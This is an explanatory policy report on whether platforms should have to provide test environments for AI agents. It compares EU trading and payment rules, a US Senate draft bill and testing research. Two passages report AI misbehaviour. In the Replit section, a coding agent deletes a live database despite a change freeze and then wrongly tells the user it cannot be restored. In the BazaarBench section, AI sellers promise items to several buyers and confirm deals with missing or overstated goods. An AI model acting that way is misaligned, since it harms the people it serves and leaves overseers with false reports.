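# Should platforms be required to provide test environments for AI agents?

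## What a test environment is and who could be made to provide one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing an order or sending a payment, rather than only answering questions. Many of those actions happen on platforms that other companies run, including marketplaces, stock exchanges, bank interfaces and booking sites. Mistakes there can cost money and expose private data, so it matters whether an agent can practise first. A test environment, or sandbox, is a separate copy or imitation of a platform where actions have no real effects. Engineers call the live system production. The policy question is whether the law should require platforms to provide test environments realistic enough for trying out agents, or whether someone else should be responsible for making agents safe.

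Meta, OpenAI and other companies are rolling out agents that make purchases on a consumer's instructions, according to Marketplace's US radio report *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Shopping platforms disagree about whether to let them in. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Amazon banned Muse, Meta's assistant, while Shopify, whose software runs shops for many independent merchants, welcomed it. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had already asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). A legal duty to provide test environments would therefore cover at least one very large platform that does not currently want such agents.

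### Buying a printer

Suppose a small office asks an AI agent to buy one printer on a large marketplace for under $300, with delivery by Friday, and to get the money back if the printer arrives broken. The agent has to search, compare, pay and possibly handle a refund.

The agent's developer can learn a lot by reading the documentation that platforms publish for their APIs, the sets of commands through which outside software deals with them. eBay lets anyone with a developer account try its search commands in a sandbox, but a developer who wants to place orders has to apply first, and eBay handles cancellations and refunds itself. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, a set of instructions for merchants selling through ChatGPT, makes refunds the merchant's job. Whom the agent should contact about a broken printer therefore depends on where it bought the printer, and the developer can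 build that in before running anything. But documentation can't show how the agent will act, such as whether it will stop and ask if the only printer that can arrive by Friday costs $310.

To find out, somebody has to run the agent, preferably without spending real money. Stripe, a payments company, gives its customers isolated test environments in which no card network processes the payments. Stripe's *Sandboxes* explains that a coding agent can open one without registering an account. With the test card numbers in Stripe's *Testing use cases*, the developer of the printer agent can make a card fail and see whether the agent reports the problem or keeps trying. The developer can also simulate a full refund, a partial refund or a dispute, or withhold the confirmation after a successful payment, which may lead a badly built agent to treat the order as failed and buy a second printer.

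Some problems appear only in production. Stripe's identity product runs no checks in a sandbox, and real disputes follow a more complicated course than simulated ones. Timing differs too. Stripe's *Rate limits* discourages customers from rehearsing a big sales event in a sandbox, which accepts 25 requests a second against 100 in live mode and simulates the call to the payment gateway. Stripe says a sandbox is "not a perfect stand-in for live API calls". Marketplaces are also hard to reproduce. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that live shops reorganise their catalogues, change their layouts and serve different versions of a page to different visitors. The last printer may sell while the agent is still comparing options, and the seller of a broken one may be slow or dishonest, which an agent using a test account never has to deal with.

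Not every agent goes through an API. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large assistant scaled back checkout inside the chat in March 2026 and returned purchases to the merchant's own checkout. A sandbox that covered only the API would leave out the web page where such purchases are completed.

Engineers use "fidelity" to mean how closely a test environment matches production in the respects that matter for the test. For the printer agent, the delay before a confirmation matters far more than the brand names in the catalogue. Production also includes systems that outsiders don't see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs firms that trade by algorithm, defines it to include market data, order routing, databases, risk controls and post-trade processing. A marketplace's production environment would include its fraud checks,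 stock records and complaints desk.

### From canned replies to a full copy

The simplest test environments return canned responses. Amazon's *Selling Partner API Sandbox*, which serves the software that sellers use, has a static version that matches each request against a pattern and returns a reply that Amazon wrote in advance. Amazon also offers business buyers a static sandbox, with guides for product search, documents and reconciliation. The printer agent could rehearse its search there but, judging by those guides, not its order. Canned replies help catch malformed requests but show little about the consequences of an agent's actions, because its orders don't reduce the stock or money available.

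Sellers' software can also use a dynamic sandbox, where a separate system works out each reply, so the shipping charge changes with the address. That system may also keep track of earlier requests. Amazon tells developers to use the dynamic sandbox to test whether their software's functions work, not how it handles heavy traffic, and limits both versions of the sandbox to five requests a second.

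Replay means running the agent on recorded data, such as last month's web pages or, for a trading program, last month's prices. *AgenticShop* (2026) describes how tests of web agents have moved from static snapshots of websites to reproducible sandboxes and, most recently, to live sites. Researchers probably moved on from snapshots because a recording does not react to what the agent does. The printer agent can compare last month's offers, but if it asks a seller for a discount, no one will answer. Similarly, a trading order big enough to push up the real price would not change the recorded price.

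A simulation supplies the missing counterparties. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built one at Microsoft in which agents for customers and agents for businesses search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. The customers' agents favoured whichever proposal arrived first, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good offers. An office using such an agent to buy a printer would get one from the seller that replied first. Canned replies would not have revealed this bias, but simulated sellers are only as realistic as their builders make them.

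The test environment closest to production is a full copy of the platform with test accounts. eBay had one early on. O'Reilly's *Climbing Out of the Sandbox*, part of an old programming guide, describes how developers could use it to create users, list items, bid and check out without paying the usual fees. The copy was often a few months behind the real site, and before going live developers still had to pass a certification, which cost individuals $100.

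Outsiders can also build an imitation of a platform, called a replica. Savadikar and colleagues, who work at Shopify and North Carolina State University, automated this for online shops. Their AI agents browse a live shop and write an anonymised description of its menus, filters and price range. Other agents then write the code for a new shop from that description alone, at about $60 a shop. Outsiders could use the same method because it starts from what a shop shows the public, but they would have to guess at fraud rules and refund decisions, which are not public.

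### Connecting correctly and behaving well

Conformance testing checks that software connects to a platform and exchanges messages with it correctly. Behavioural testing checks what the software does, and what it causes, under varied and stressed conditions. The European Commission's trading regulation covers them in separate articles. One requires a conformance test to verify that an algorithm interacts as intended with the exchange's matching logic, which pairs buyers with sellers, and can handle the exchange's data. The other requires that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress.

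Conformance tests for agent shopping already exist, and several of them test the merchant's systems. OpenAI asks merchants to show, in a sandbox, that order totals change with the shipping option and that an out-of-stock item or a declined card produces the right error. Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* offers merchants a similar check of their checkout systems against Google's standard for agent purchases. For people building agents, Google's *Under the Hood* provides a demo flower shop that runs on the developer's computer and lets an agent apply a discount and check out.

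To meet one item on OpenAI's list, a merchant has to show that repeating a request with the same identifying key returns the same result, so that a retry does not buy a second printer. This protects the office only if the agent reuses the key. An agent that starts a new order instead can still buy two printers, even if its messages contain no errors.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, measured how much bad behaviour can get through a platform's normal process. They ran a simulated second-hand market with 100 AI traders for 30 simulated days, three times with different models, and saved each market's final state. They then made copies, handed 20 of the traders in each copy to a model under test, and continued trading for seven more days under ordinary instructions, under deadline pressure, or with orders to exploit the other traders. The market's software does not reserve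 an item when a seller accepts an offer, so a seller can accept more than one. All five tested models tried to promise the same item to several buyers under ordinary instructions, and all did so more often under deadline pressure. In 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals under ordinary instructions, both sides confirmed the deal as complete even though the item was missing or its condition was overstated. Under orders to exploit, the share was 33.4%.

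These rates come from an invented market and are not a forecast for eBay. But this kind of experiment requires a test environment, because no one can rerun the same week on eBay with a different model. The result also matters for how a legislator would word a duty, because a platform could supply a sandbox that checks every message and still leave developers unable to see any of this.

### Who knows what

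A law could make the platform, the developer who builds the agent, or the operator responsible for testing. The operator is the firm or person that puts the agent to work and answers for it, such as the office in the printer example. In practice, one company can hold two of these roles, as Meta does by building Muse and running it for consumers. Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* offers other firms' engineers a blueprint for commerce agents, including guardrails and harnesses (the software around the model), so in that case two companies share the developer's role.

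Catching the double order in advance takes knowledge from the marketplace, the developer and the office, because each lacks something the others know. The marketplace knows how its ranking, fraud checks and refunds work, how often confirmations go missing on a busy day, and what it plans to change next month. It does not know what the office told the agent, so two printers ordered a minute apart look to it like a purchase by an office that needs two. The developer knows which model and tools the agent uses and what the agent does when a confirmation fails to arrive, but sees only the public parts of the marketplace and cannot foresee every instruction. The office knows that it wanted one printer and that $300 was the limit, but very likely knows nothing about retries.

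Bansal and colleagues built a related split into their simulation. Customers' agents don't initially know which businesses can fill a request or at what price, and businesses' agents don't initially know customers' budgets or preferences. Evidence is also unevenly held. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, only the agent has a record of the terms displayed when it decides, so a later dispute over the refund is hard for the marketplace to settle.

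The party that provides a test environment need not be responsible for the testing. Under the European Commission's regulation, a trading firm may use its own test environment or one from an exchange or a vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing in either case.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Lawmakers also use "sandbox" to mean a government programme. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises a trial of a new product and often relaxes some rules during it. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British regulation of financial technology in 2016. Under Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, member states must have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly. A company agrees a plan with the authority, tests its system for a limited time before putting it on the market, and receives a report at the end.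 If it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it is exempt from administrative fines for breaches of the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to others.

A regulatory sandbox can include real use. Utah's programme has let the healthcare platform Doctronic try out AI prescription refills that depart from the state's usual medical rules, according to *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2* by ETO, a group that catalogues AI laws. Participants in Utah get 12 months, with a possible extension, and the agreement can set how many users they serve and where. Texas allows three years and requires quarterly reports. The printer agent could join a programme like these and spend real money under official supervision, but its developer might still have no copy of the marketplace to practise on, because the government has the duty to set up the programme.

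### Three positions

Some think the law should require platforms to provide realistic test environments for the agents that act on them, as European rules already require exchanges and banks to do for other software. Others would leave testing to developers and operators, who would build or buy their own environments and be responsible for what their agents do. Still others would rely on controls on the live platform, such as spending limits, monitoring and staged release, in which an agent starts with small, closely watched purchases and gradually moves up to larger ones.

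## The case for a duty on platforms, and the laws that already impose one

European trading firms have already argued for good test environments run by platforms, because their software places orders on exchanges without a person approving each one. In December 2020 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's markets regulator, opened a consultation on how EU law treats algorithmic trading. The 2014 directive MiFID II and the regulations under it already required exchanges to provide test environments. ESMA asked whether these environments suited the software firms were testing, whether exchanges should offer tougher scenarios, and whether the exchanges' testing duties overlapped with the firms' own. The consultation closed on 12 March 2021, according to Markets Media, and ESMA published its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) that September.

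Investment firms told ESMA that proper testing depends mainly on the exchanges' facilities, because exchanges are "best placed to simulate the trading conditions that prevail on their platforms". A couple of respondents asked for two environments, one running the exchange's current software and the other its next release. Only the exchange could provide the second, because outsiders can't copy software that hasn't been released.

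The trading-software company TraderServe (2021) argued that an algorithm under test has to interact with a realistic simulated market and with other algorithms, which replaying old market data does not allow. An exchange sees every member's orders, so it has better data for building such a simulation than any single member does.

The firms had an interest in this answer, since a good environment run by an exchange saves them from building one. Exchanges replied that only the firm can test its algorithm and certify that it is sound, but they accepted that they should provide the environments and ask members to confirm that they had tested. Most respondents who addressed this agreed that exchanges should provide adequate, reliable environments. The two sides disagreed about who is responsible for the testing. EU law imposes duties on both, and most of the respondents who saw an overlap between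 those duties thought it useful.

The argument from knowledge is probably stronger for online marketplaces than for exchanges, which publish their order-matching rules. Marketplaces keep their fraud checks secret and can change how they rank products without telling anyone.

### Harm to strangers and the cost of copies

If the printer agent buys two printers, the office bears most of the cost and will presumably be more careful next time. The argument for a legal duty is stronger when someone else bears the loss. In Wang and colleagues' simulated second-hand market, AI sellers promised one item to several buyers, and the disappointed buyers had no say in how carefully anyone had tested the sellers. A developer who skips tests saves money, while part of the loss falls on people who have no contract with the developer. In a financial market, those people include everyone else trading the same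 share. ESMA therefore proposed that testing should detect whether an algorithm amplifies price movements with no real economic cause.

Such harm is a reason to require testing, but not necessarily to put the duty on the platform. A law could instead make operators liable for whatever their agents do, which would encourage them to test. The case for a duty on platforms therefore depends on the point about knowledge. Even an operator facing heavy liability can't test its agent against a fraud check that only the marketplace can reproduce. It can buy insurance, restrict the agent or keep it off the marketplace, but none of these shows how the agent would have behaved.

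Supporters of a duty can also argue that it would lower the total cost of building and maintaining test environments. Suppose 200 developers want to test their agents on 50 large platforms. If every developer replicates every platform, they will build 10,000 replicas and have to update each one whenever the original changes. If the platforms provide the environments, only 50 have to be built and updated.

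This arithmetic overstates the savings, because one vendor could build a replica and sell it to all 200 developers. Replicas can also be very cheap. At the $60 a shop that Savadikar and colleagues reported, 200 separate copies of one shop would cost $12,000, and a large marketplace would surely spend more than that on a full copy with support staff. But where outsiders have to guess how a platform works, as with its rules for refusing a refund, an environment run by the platform is the only one likely to be right, and it is also cheaper than 200 separate guesses.

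Someone still has to pay for the test environments. Respondents told ESMA that some exchanges charge for access, that this could discourage members from testing, and that exchanges should not treat the environments as a source of profit.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a customer's live database on Replit, which hosts customers' programs and supplies the agent that writes them. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, wrote on X that he had ordered a freeze on changes but the agent deleted the data anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

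Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X within days that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this unacceptable. He wrote that over the weekend the company had started rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases, and that staging environments, where customers can test changes before they go live, would follow.

Lemkin's instructions did not protect him, and he could not control how Replit connected its agent to its databases. Replit could, and it began fixing the problem within days. This supports the claim that whoever runs a system is best placed to separate testing from production.

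The Replit case is weaker evidence for a law, because Replit acted without one. The customer and the agent were both Replit's, so the company had good reason to fix the problem. Amazon has no comparable reason to build a test environment for Meta's Muse, which Amazon wants off its site.

### What exchanges must provide

Article 48(6) of MiFID II requires trading venues, meaning exchanges and similar systems, to ensure that algorithmic trading cannot create or contribute to disorderly trading conditions. According to ESMA's summary, a venue must require its members to test their algorithms appropriately and must provide environments for that testing. It must also have tools to manage any disorder that algorithms still cause.

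The directive's definition of algorithmic trading covers any computer algorithm that decides such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. An AI agent trading shares would therefore fall under the definition.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) contains the details and governs trading venues as Regulation 2017/589 governs trading firms. ESMA reads it as covering every venue except those that trade by voice, so it applies even to electronic venues that prohibit algorithmic trading. A venue can, however, apply some requirements in proportion to the amount of algorithmic trading it has. A shopping law written the same way would apply to Amazon even if Amazon banned AI agents.

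Article 9, headed *Conformance testing*, requires members to take a test before they first connect to the venue and before they deploy or substantially update an algorithm. The test must cover basic functions such as submitting, changing and cancelling an order, as well as the matching and data checks that the regulation for trading firms also requires.

The test then covers what happens when the connection drops, the price feed stops, or the venue limits the flow of messages. It includes the command that cancels a member's open orders if the connection drops. It also covers recovery, such as resuming during the trading day or handling an instrument the venue has suspended.

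The venue has to provide an environment for these tests, and members have to use it. Staff with sufficient knowledge must support it, and the instruments available for testing must represent every class traded on the live venue. The environment must be open during general market hours or at scheduled times outside them. Prospective members can also use it to practise before the venue admits them. The results go only to the member who took the test.

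A marketplace could run a test like this for shopping agents. The printer agent would place an order, change it and cancel it. Then the marketplace would cut the connection just after payment and see whether the agent checked for an existing order or placed a new one. A conformance test can catch the double purchase if its designers think to test for a lost confirmation. It would not catch an agent that buys from whichever seller replies first, because every message in that purchase is correct.

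Article 10, *Testing the members' algorithms to avoid disorderly trading conditions*, covers how algorithms behave. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a member must certify that it has tested the algorithm to avoid contributing to disorderly trading, and explain how it did the testing. The venue must provide a test environment and can choose between two kinds under Article 10(2).

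The regulation describes two kinds of test environment. One is a simulation that reproduces production "as realistically as possible", including disorderly conditions, and lets members test the scenarios they consider relevant. The other is a set of testing symbols, which are dummy instruments defined and maintained by the venue. According to the regulation's recitals, a venue that offers testing symbols has met its duty, but it should describe them in as much detail as it does real contracts.

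A venue that offers only dummy shares can comply with a law about disorderly markets without simulating one. A dummy share has no owners who might panic and no news that could move its price. A member can use it to check how an order travels through the system, but to test in a falling market, someone would have to simulate the fall, and this option does not require the venue to do so.

Members don't have to use the venue's test environment. They can send the venue a declaration that they have tested elsewhere, and under the recitals, the venue doesn't have to check whether the method was adequate or what the test found. ESMA heard that some investment firms didn't seem to know they had to explain their testing, because that requirement appears only in the regulation addressed to venues. TraderServe urged ESMA to copy the requirement into the regulation for firms.

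Most respondents in ESMA's tally found the venues' test environments fit for purpose, though a number wanted more realistic ones. FIA EPTA (2021), an association of trading firms, also considered them fit for purpose and opposed prescribed scenarios, but saw room for improvement at some venues. FIA (2021), a trade association for the futures industry, also suggested improvements.

### What banks must provide

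Banks have a duty with a different purpose. EU payment law makes them open their customers' accounts to licensed competitors, which is roughly the position Amazon would be in if the law made it admit Muse. With the customer's consent, one kind of licensed firm may read account data and another may start payments from the account. The law also requires banks to provide a test facility, presumably because a right to connect is little use to a newcomer whose first attempt has to move a customer's real money. Without one, a bank that disliked the competition could let newcomers fail in front of their customers and then use the failures as an argument against them.

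Article 30(5) of Regulation 2018/389 requires a bank to make available "a testing facility, including support, for connection and functional testing" at least six months before it launches a new access interface. The bank may not share sensitive information through the facility.

Firms that have applied for authorisation but not yet received it can also use the facility. Article 30 also requires banks to give at least three months' notice of technical changes, except in emergencies. It requires the interface documentation to be free but has no provision on the price of the test facility.

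The duty covers only "connection and functional testing". A developer can find out whether a payment request works and what happens when the bank rejects it. The bank does not have to simulate a customer who gives confusing instructions, or a fraudster who tricks an agent into paying the wrong account.

An AI agent could be tested in a bank's facility only through the company that provides it. If the printer agent paid directly from the office's bank account, its provider could test it there once the provider had a licence or had applied for one. An office that had built its own agent would not have this right.

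In the United Kingdom, Open Banking publishes a common standard for bank interfaces, and its *Testing Facility* (2026) describes what a good test facility should provide. The facility should offer all the functions of the live interface that outside firms use, including error codes and requests that ought to fail. It should copy the live security settings and the bank's process for admitting new firms, and it should have enough varied dummy data and test accounts to show what real customers would encounter. If the facility is good enough, a developer can then connect the same code to the live bank.

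Open Banking also recommends letting software log in to test accounts without a person present, so that developers can run many tests in a row. This would be especially useful for AI agents, which may act differently each time they get the same task. But banks may ignore the recommendations on the list, except those that are direct regulatory guidance. Open Banking does not expect the test facility to handle production volumes, so tests there would not show what happens when thousands of agents try to pay at once.

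The European Union is replacing these payment rules. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that negotiators reached a political agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025 and that the Council of the EU published a compromise text in April 2026, with formal adoption still to come. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which means February 2028 at the earliest. Banks will therefore probably have to keep their test facilities until then. What happens afterwards depends on the final text and the accompanying technical standards.

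### A right of access in the United States

The nearest American equivalent is a bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced on 21 July 2026. It went to the Senate commerce committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require large platforms to let users send an AI agent in their place, "on the same terms as a user". The agents would use a separate interface that the platform maintains, rather than operating the user's browser.

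Senator Mark Warner's office published the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June. It would apply to online services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, including shops, social media, personal finance and AI services. These platforms would have to admit agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and a platform that connects its own agent would have to offer competing agents an equivalent interface.

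Companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Their agents would have to follow the user's directions, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records of what they do.

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, places the draft in a line of rules that forced dominant companies to open their networks. In 1968 American regulators made telephone monopolies accept devices from other suppliers, and a 1996 law let customers keep their number when they changed provider. The EU's Digital Markets Act required the largest platforms to work with competitors' services, though Goodman notes that this has been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple. A platform that complies reluctantly can make access technically possible but unpleasant to use. A test environment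 would let a newcomer reproduce the fault, making it much easier to show a regulator that an interface doesn't work.

The draft does not require platforms to provide a test environment, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions no such requirement in its account of the bill as introduced. The closest provision would require platforms to give competing providers complete and accurate documentation of the interface within 120 days of enactment, but only what is necessary to develop and operate compatible products. Platforms would also have to give reasonable notice of changes that affect agents.

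The lack of a test environment would cause problems for other parts of the draft. A platform could set privacy and security standards and shut out an agent that fails them. The provider would then have 14 days (a provisional figure in the draft) to bring the agent up to standard, and the platform could keep the agent out until the provider showed it had done so. But the provider would have no right to a place to test the fix. It could appeal to the FTC, which would have to decide whether the platform's refusal was arbitrary.

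Certification has a similar gap. The FTC could recognise independent bodies to assess agents, and a certificate would create a presumption that the agent meets its duties. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office says this is partly meant to speed up advance vetting. But if a marketplace provides no test environment, a certifier can test how an agent handles a refused refund there only by using a replica or making real purchases.

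The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets fines, so an error repeated across 10,000 accounts could count as 10,000 violations. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft doesn't settle how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the losses when an agent exceeds its authority. The draft leaves part of that problem to a group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake".

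Congress could close the gap with a clause modelled on the banks' duty, which takes up one paragraph of Article 30. The separate interface would help because a platform would know exactly what to copy. A clause that required only connection and functional testing would let a provider test orders, cancellations and refunds. The platform would not have to include slow sellers or misleading offers unless Congress explicitly required them.

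Under the draft, the FTC must issue regulations to implement the law, and it might also try to add a test-environment requirement to them. A platform could object that Congress had asked only for documentation.

Another of Warner's bills, the Secure AI Development Act, would establish a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced AI models before deployment, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Because the bill concerns the models themselves, passing such a test would not show the developer of the printer agent how a particular marketplace handles a lost confirmation.

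No law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to require platforms in general to provide test environments for AI agents. The European duties apply to software of any kind that trades on a financial venue or works with bank accounts through a licensed provider, so they cover AI agents only in those two cases. A marketplace, hotel booking site or airline can admit or refuse agents without providing a test environment.

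## The case for leaving testing to those who build and run agents

A developer can test an agent even where no law requires platforms to help. Some would keep the law that way and expect whoever builds or runs an agent to find a way to test it and take responsibility for the result. Exchanges took much the same view of trading software in ESMA's 2021 review, saying that trading firms were solely responsible for the soundness of their algorithms.

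The Federation of European Securities Exchanges (FESE, 2021) divided responsibility according to the tools each side has. Exchanges can limit disorder with price collars, which reject orders too far from the current price, and with mechanisms for managing volatility. Firms should test and certify the algorithms they deploy. Exchanges have an obvious interest in this division, since judging members' algorithms would cost them money and expose them to blame for wrong judgements. Their reasons are still good, and most also apply to AI agents.

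### Knowing what counts as a failure

Nobody can grade a test without knowing the right result. Suppose the printer agent finds nothing under $300 that will arrive by Friday and buys a $310 printer instead. Some offices would be grateful and others would want a refund. The marketplace can check that the order went through, but only the office, or a developer who has asked the office, can say whether the agent should have placed it.

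FIA EPTA, an association of 30 firms that trade with their own money, told ESMA that only the firm using an algorithm can judge whether a testing method suits it. It feared that if a regulator set specific scenarios, firms would have to run them on every algorithm, suitable or not. It also pointed out that trading systems change faster than regulations do. A fixed test for shopping agents could become outdated in the same way. If it were designed mainly around placing orders, it would be little use for an agent that mostly disputes refunds with sellers.

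ESMA largely accepted the point. It kept the duties on both sides but proposed that the firms' testing rules specify outcomes, such as not adding to excessive volatility, and let each firm choose how to test.

FIA EPTA also argued that firms already have good reason to test, because an algorithm that misbehaves makes trades the firm never wanted and can lose it money. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) (2015) cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million after coding errors led its automated system to build up unintended positions in shares. The prospect of such a loss ought to make any firm careful, though it evidently didn't prevent the errors at Knight.

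The incentive to test is weaker for shopping agents, because the operator suffers losses that the developer could have prevented. A trading firm that writes its own algorithms loses money when they fail and can fix the code. When the printer agent buys a second printer, the office pays, and the developer loses nothing unless the office can claim compensation or takes its business elsewhere. Anyone who wants to rely on incentives should therefore want developers to bear some of the operators' losses.

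### One agent, several platforms

Some respondents to ESMA gave a more practical reason for leaving behavioural testing to firms. This testing often requires simulating several exchanges and data sources at once. A single exchange can reproduce its own market but would have to guess how the others behave. Firms run these simulations in environments they design and maintain themselves.

The printer agent could fail in this way. Suppose it orders from one marketplace, receives no confirmation, and then orders from another. Each marketplace has received one valid order, and the agent would have passed a test at either of them. To catch the duplicate order, the developer has to run the agent against both marketplaces at once and make the first withhold its confirmation.

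That test still requires a working imitation of each marketplace. If both marketplaces offered sandboxes, the developer could connect the agent to both, as long as each stocked a suitable printer. The developer is clearly the right party to design and run such a test, but the marketplaces may well be the right ones to supply the sandboxes.

Separate tests at every platform also take time. Respondents complained to ESMA that exchanges' criteria and procedures differ enough to produce different results. Some certification tests are so awkward that firms write a special version of their software to take them, then trade with a version that nobody has certified. An agent that shops on 50 platforms could face 50 such tests. FESE doubted that testing requirements would by themselves make markets safer when firms run most algorithms on several exchanges, and it had more confidence in limits on live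 orders.

### Who answers for the test

If both the marketplace and the operator have to test an agent, each may do less, hoping the other will catch what it misses. The operator might also point to the marketplace's test when something goes wrong. The worry is reasonable, but finance offers little evidence for it. Even FESE welcomed the overlap between exchanges' and firms' duties, on the grounds that the two sets of rules make clear who does what. FIA EPTA wanted to remove any overlaps but didn't think there were many.

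The regulator's later *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) says that an investment firm that buys or outsources an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules, including those on testing. The firm has to understand and control how its supplier designs, tests and operates the algorithm. Its contract should let it see the test records and stop the trading without asking the supplier's permission.

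Responsibility can still fall on two firms at once. If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm must comply with the rules. If both firms trade by algorithm, both must comply. A broker that lets clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's own trading code must also make sure those clients comply. So "solely" means that a firm can't pass its duty on to a supplier, though other firms in the chain may have duties of their own.

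ESMA (2026) published the briefing on 26 February as a non-binding aid to national supervisors, whose practices on testing and outsourcing had diverged. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, advises investment firms to make sure their contracts give them enough access to and control over suppliers' algorithms.

In the briefing, ESMA also expects firms to retest an algorithm after any change that may alter its behaviour or risk. Its examples include moving to a new trading venue, replacing a data feed and retraining a machine-learning component. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm whose trading agent runs on a rented language model would presumably have to retest whenever the supplier updated the model, so it would need to know about each update.

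Neither MiFID II nor the regulation for trading firms mentions AI. ESMA nevertheless recommends that supervisors look at how firms deal with AI in their annual self-assessments, and it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That could be difficult for a firm that is responsible for testing but didn't build the model. In 2021, respondents told ESMA that suppliers' intellectual property rights kept firms from seeing the code and data they needed for proper tests.

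This rule suits investment firms, which hold licences, employ compliance staff and can negotiate with suppliers. A small office that buys one printer has none of these advantages. If a legislator copied the rule unchanged, the office would be solely responsible for a model that it could neither inspect nor test. For consumers and small businesses, it would make more sense to put the duty on the company that builds the agent or offers it to the public, as Meta does with Muse. That would be consistent with this position, whose supporters object only to putting the duty on the marketplace.

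### How trading firms test in practice

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, gives some idea of what happens when firms run their own tests. The UK kept the European testing rules for trading firms after leaving the EU. The FCA chose ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, that varied in size and in their approach to algorithmic trading. It read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met firms to discuss particular areas in more detail.

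Most of the firms wrote their own algorithms and simulated trading in their own environments. Some invented stressful scenarios, some replayed past periods of market stress, and others did both. The better firms chose especially turbulent periods and added new ones as they occurred. Some firms had begun to run simulations frequently and routinely, not only for new algorithms or big changes.

Most firms also carried out the conformance tests that the rules require, and some ran many more than the exchange asked for. Some firms told the FCA that the procedures differed significantly between exchanges. This supports the complaint in ESMA's review about inconsistent tests, although a shared standard would address it just as well as leaving all testing to firms.

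The weaknesses are just as relevant. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or seemed to cover too few market scenarios, and some firms had no formal written testing procedures. Some focused more on whether an algorithm worked than on whether it might behave improperly, and looked for misconduct mainly after the trades. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some didn't understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithm. Most businesses that use AI agents will likewise use other companies' agents and rely on the supplier's testing.

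The FCA describes its findings with words like "most" and "some", and it relied heavily on what firms wrote about themselves. Every firm in its sample was a specialist whose whole business is trading. If some of them produce thin simulations despite legal rules and a regulator's supervision, an ordinary shop or office with no such rules will very probably do worse. The review does show that capable firms can build serious test environments of their own, though they have an advantage over developers of shopping agents because exchanges commonly make their historical data available for testing.

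### The American attempt to require test environments

The United States came close to imposing the same duty as Europe. In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) for the futures exchanges it oversees. Automated systems already took part in more than 60% of the futures trading the CFTC had analysed over about two years.

Section 40.21 would have required exchanges to provide a test environment in which trading firms could simulate production trading. Firms would have had access to past transactions, orders and messages, and could have used the environment to check that their risk controls worked. The CFTC expected it to reveal problems that a firm had missed in its own test environment. This is a direct argument against leaving all testing to firms, because developers' simulations tend to leave out whatever the developers have overlooked.

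The CFTC did not estimate the cost of this requirement. It believed that most if not all exchanges already had suitable test environments and would face no significant cost to comply. Its main evidence was a trade association's comment, from an earlier round, that "many, if not all" exchanges offered members a test facility. It did estimate that upgrading existing risk controls to meet another section would cost each of 15 exchanges $155,520. Legislators therefore can't learn from Regulation AT what a marketplace would pay to build a test environment from scratch.

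The industry disliked the package, but mostly for other reasons. The trade association FIA (2016), which prepared its response with more than 200 people in ten working groups, called the testing rules for firms too prescriptive. It objected that they applied the same requirements to businesses of very different size and complexity. Testing against historical data, for example, may not show whether a system that only routes orders is working. FIA wanted the CFTC to require firms to have testing policies suited to their circumstances, but let each firm decide the details. It also thought the CFTC had underestimated the costs, though it hadn't had time to produce its own figures.

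These complaints were about what firms would have to do. FIA was much friendlier to exchanges providing test environments. In its 2013 comments on the CFTC's first ideas, it had encouraged exchanges to develop "more robust test environments" closer to production.

The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016 and received 100 comment letters over three rounds. It voted three to two to withdraw the whole package in June 2020. In CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority specifically rejected making more trading firms register, making them hand over source code without a subpoena, and prescribing specific risk controls. It did not single out test environments, which seem to have been dropped with the rest of the package.

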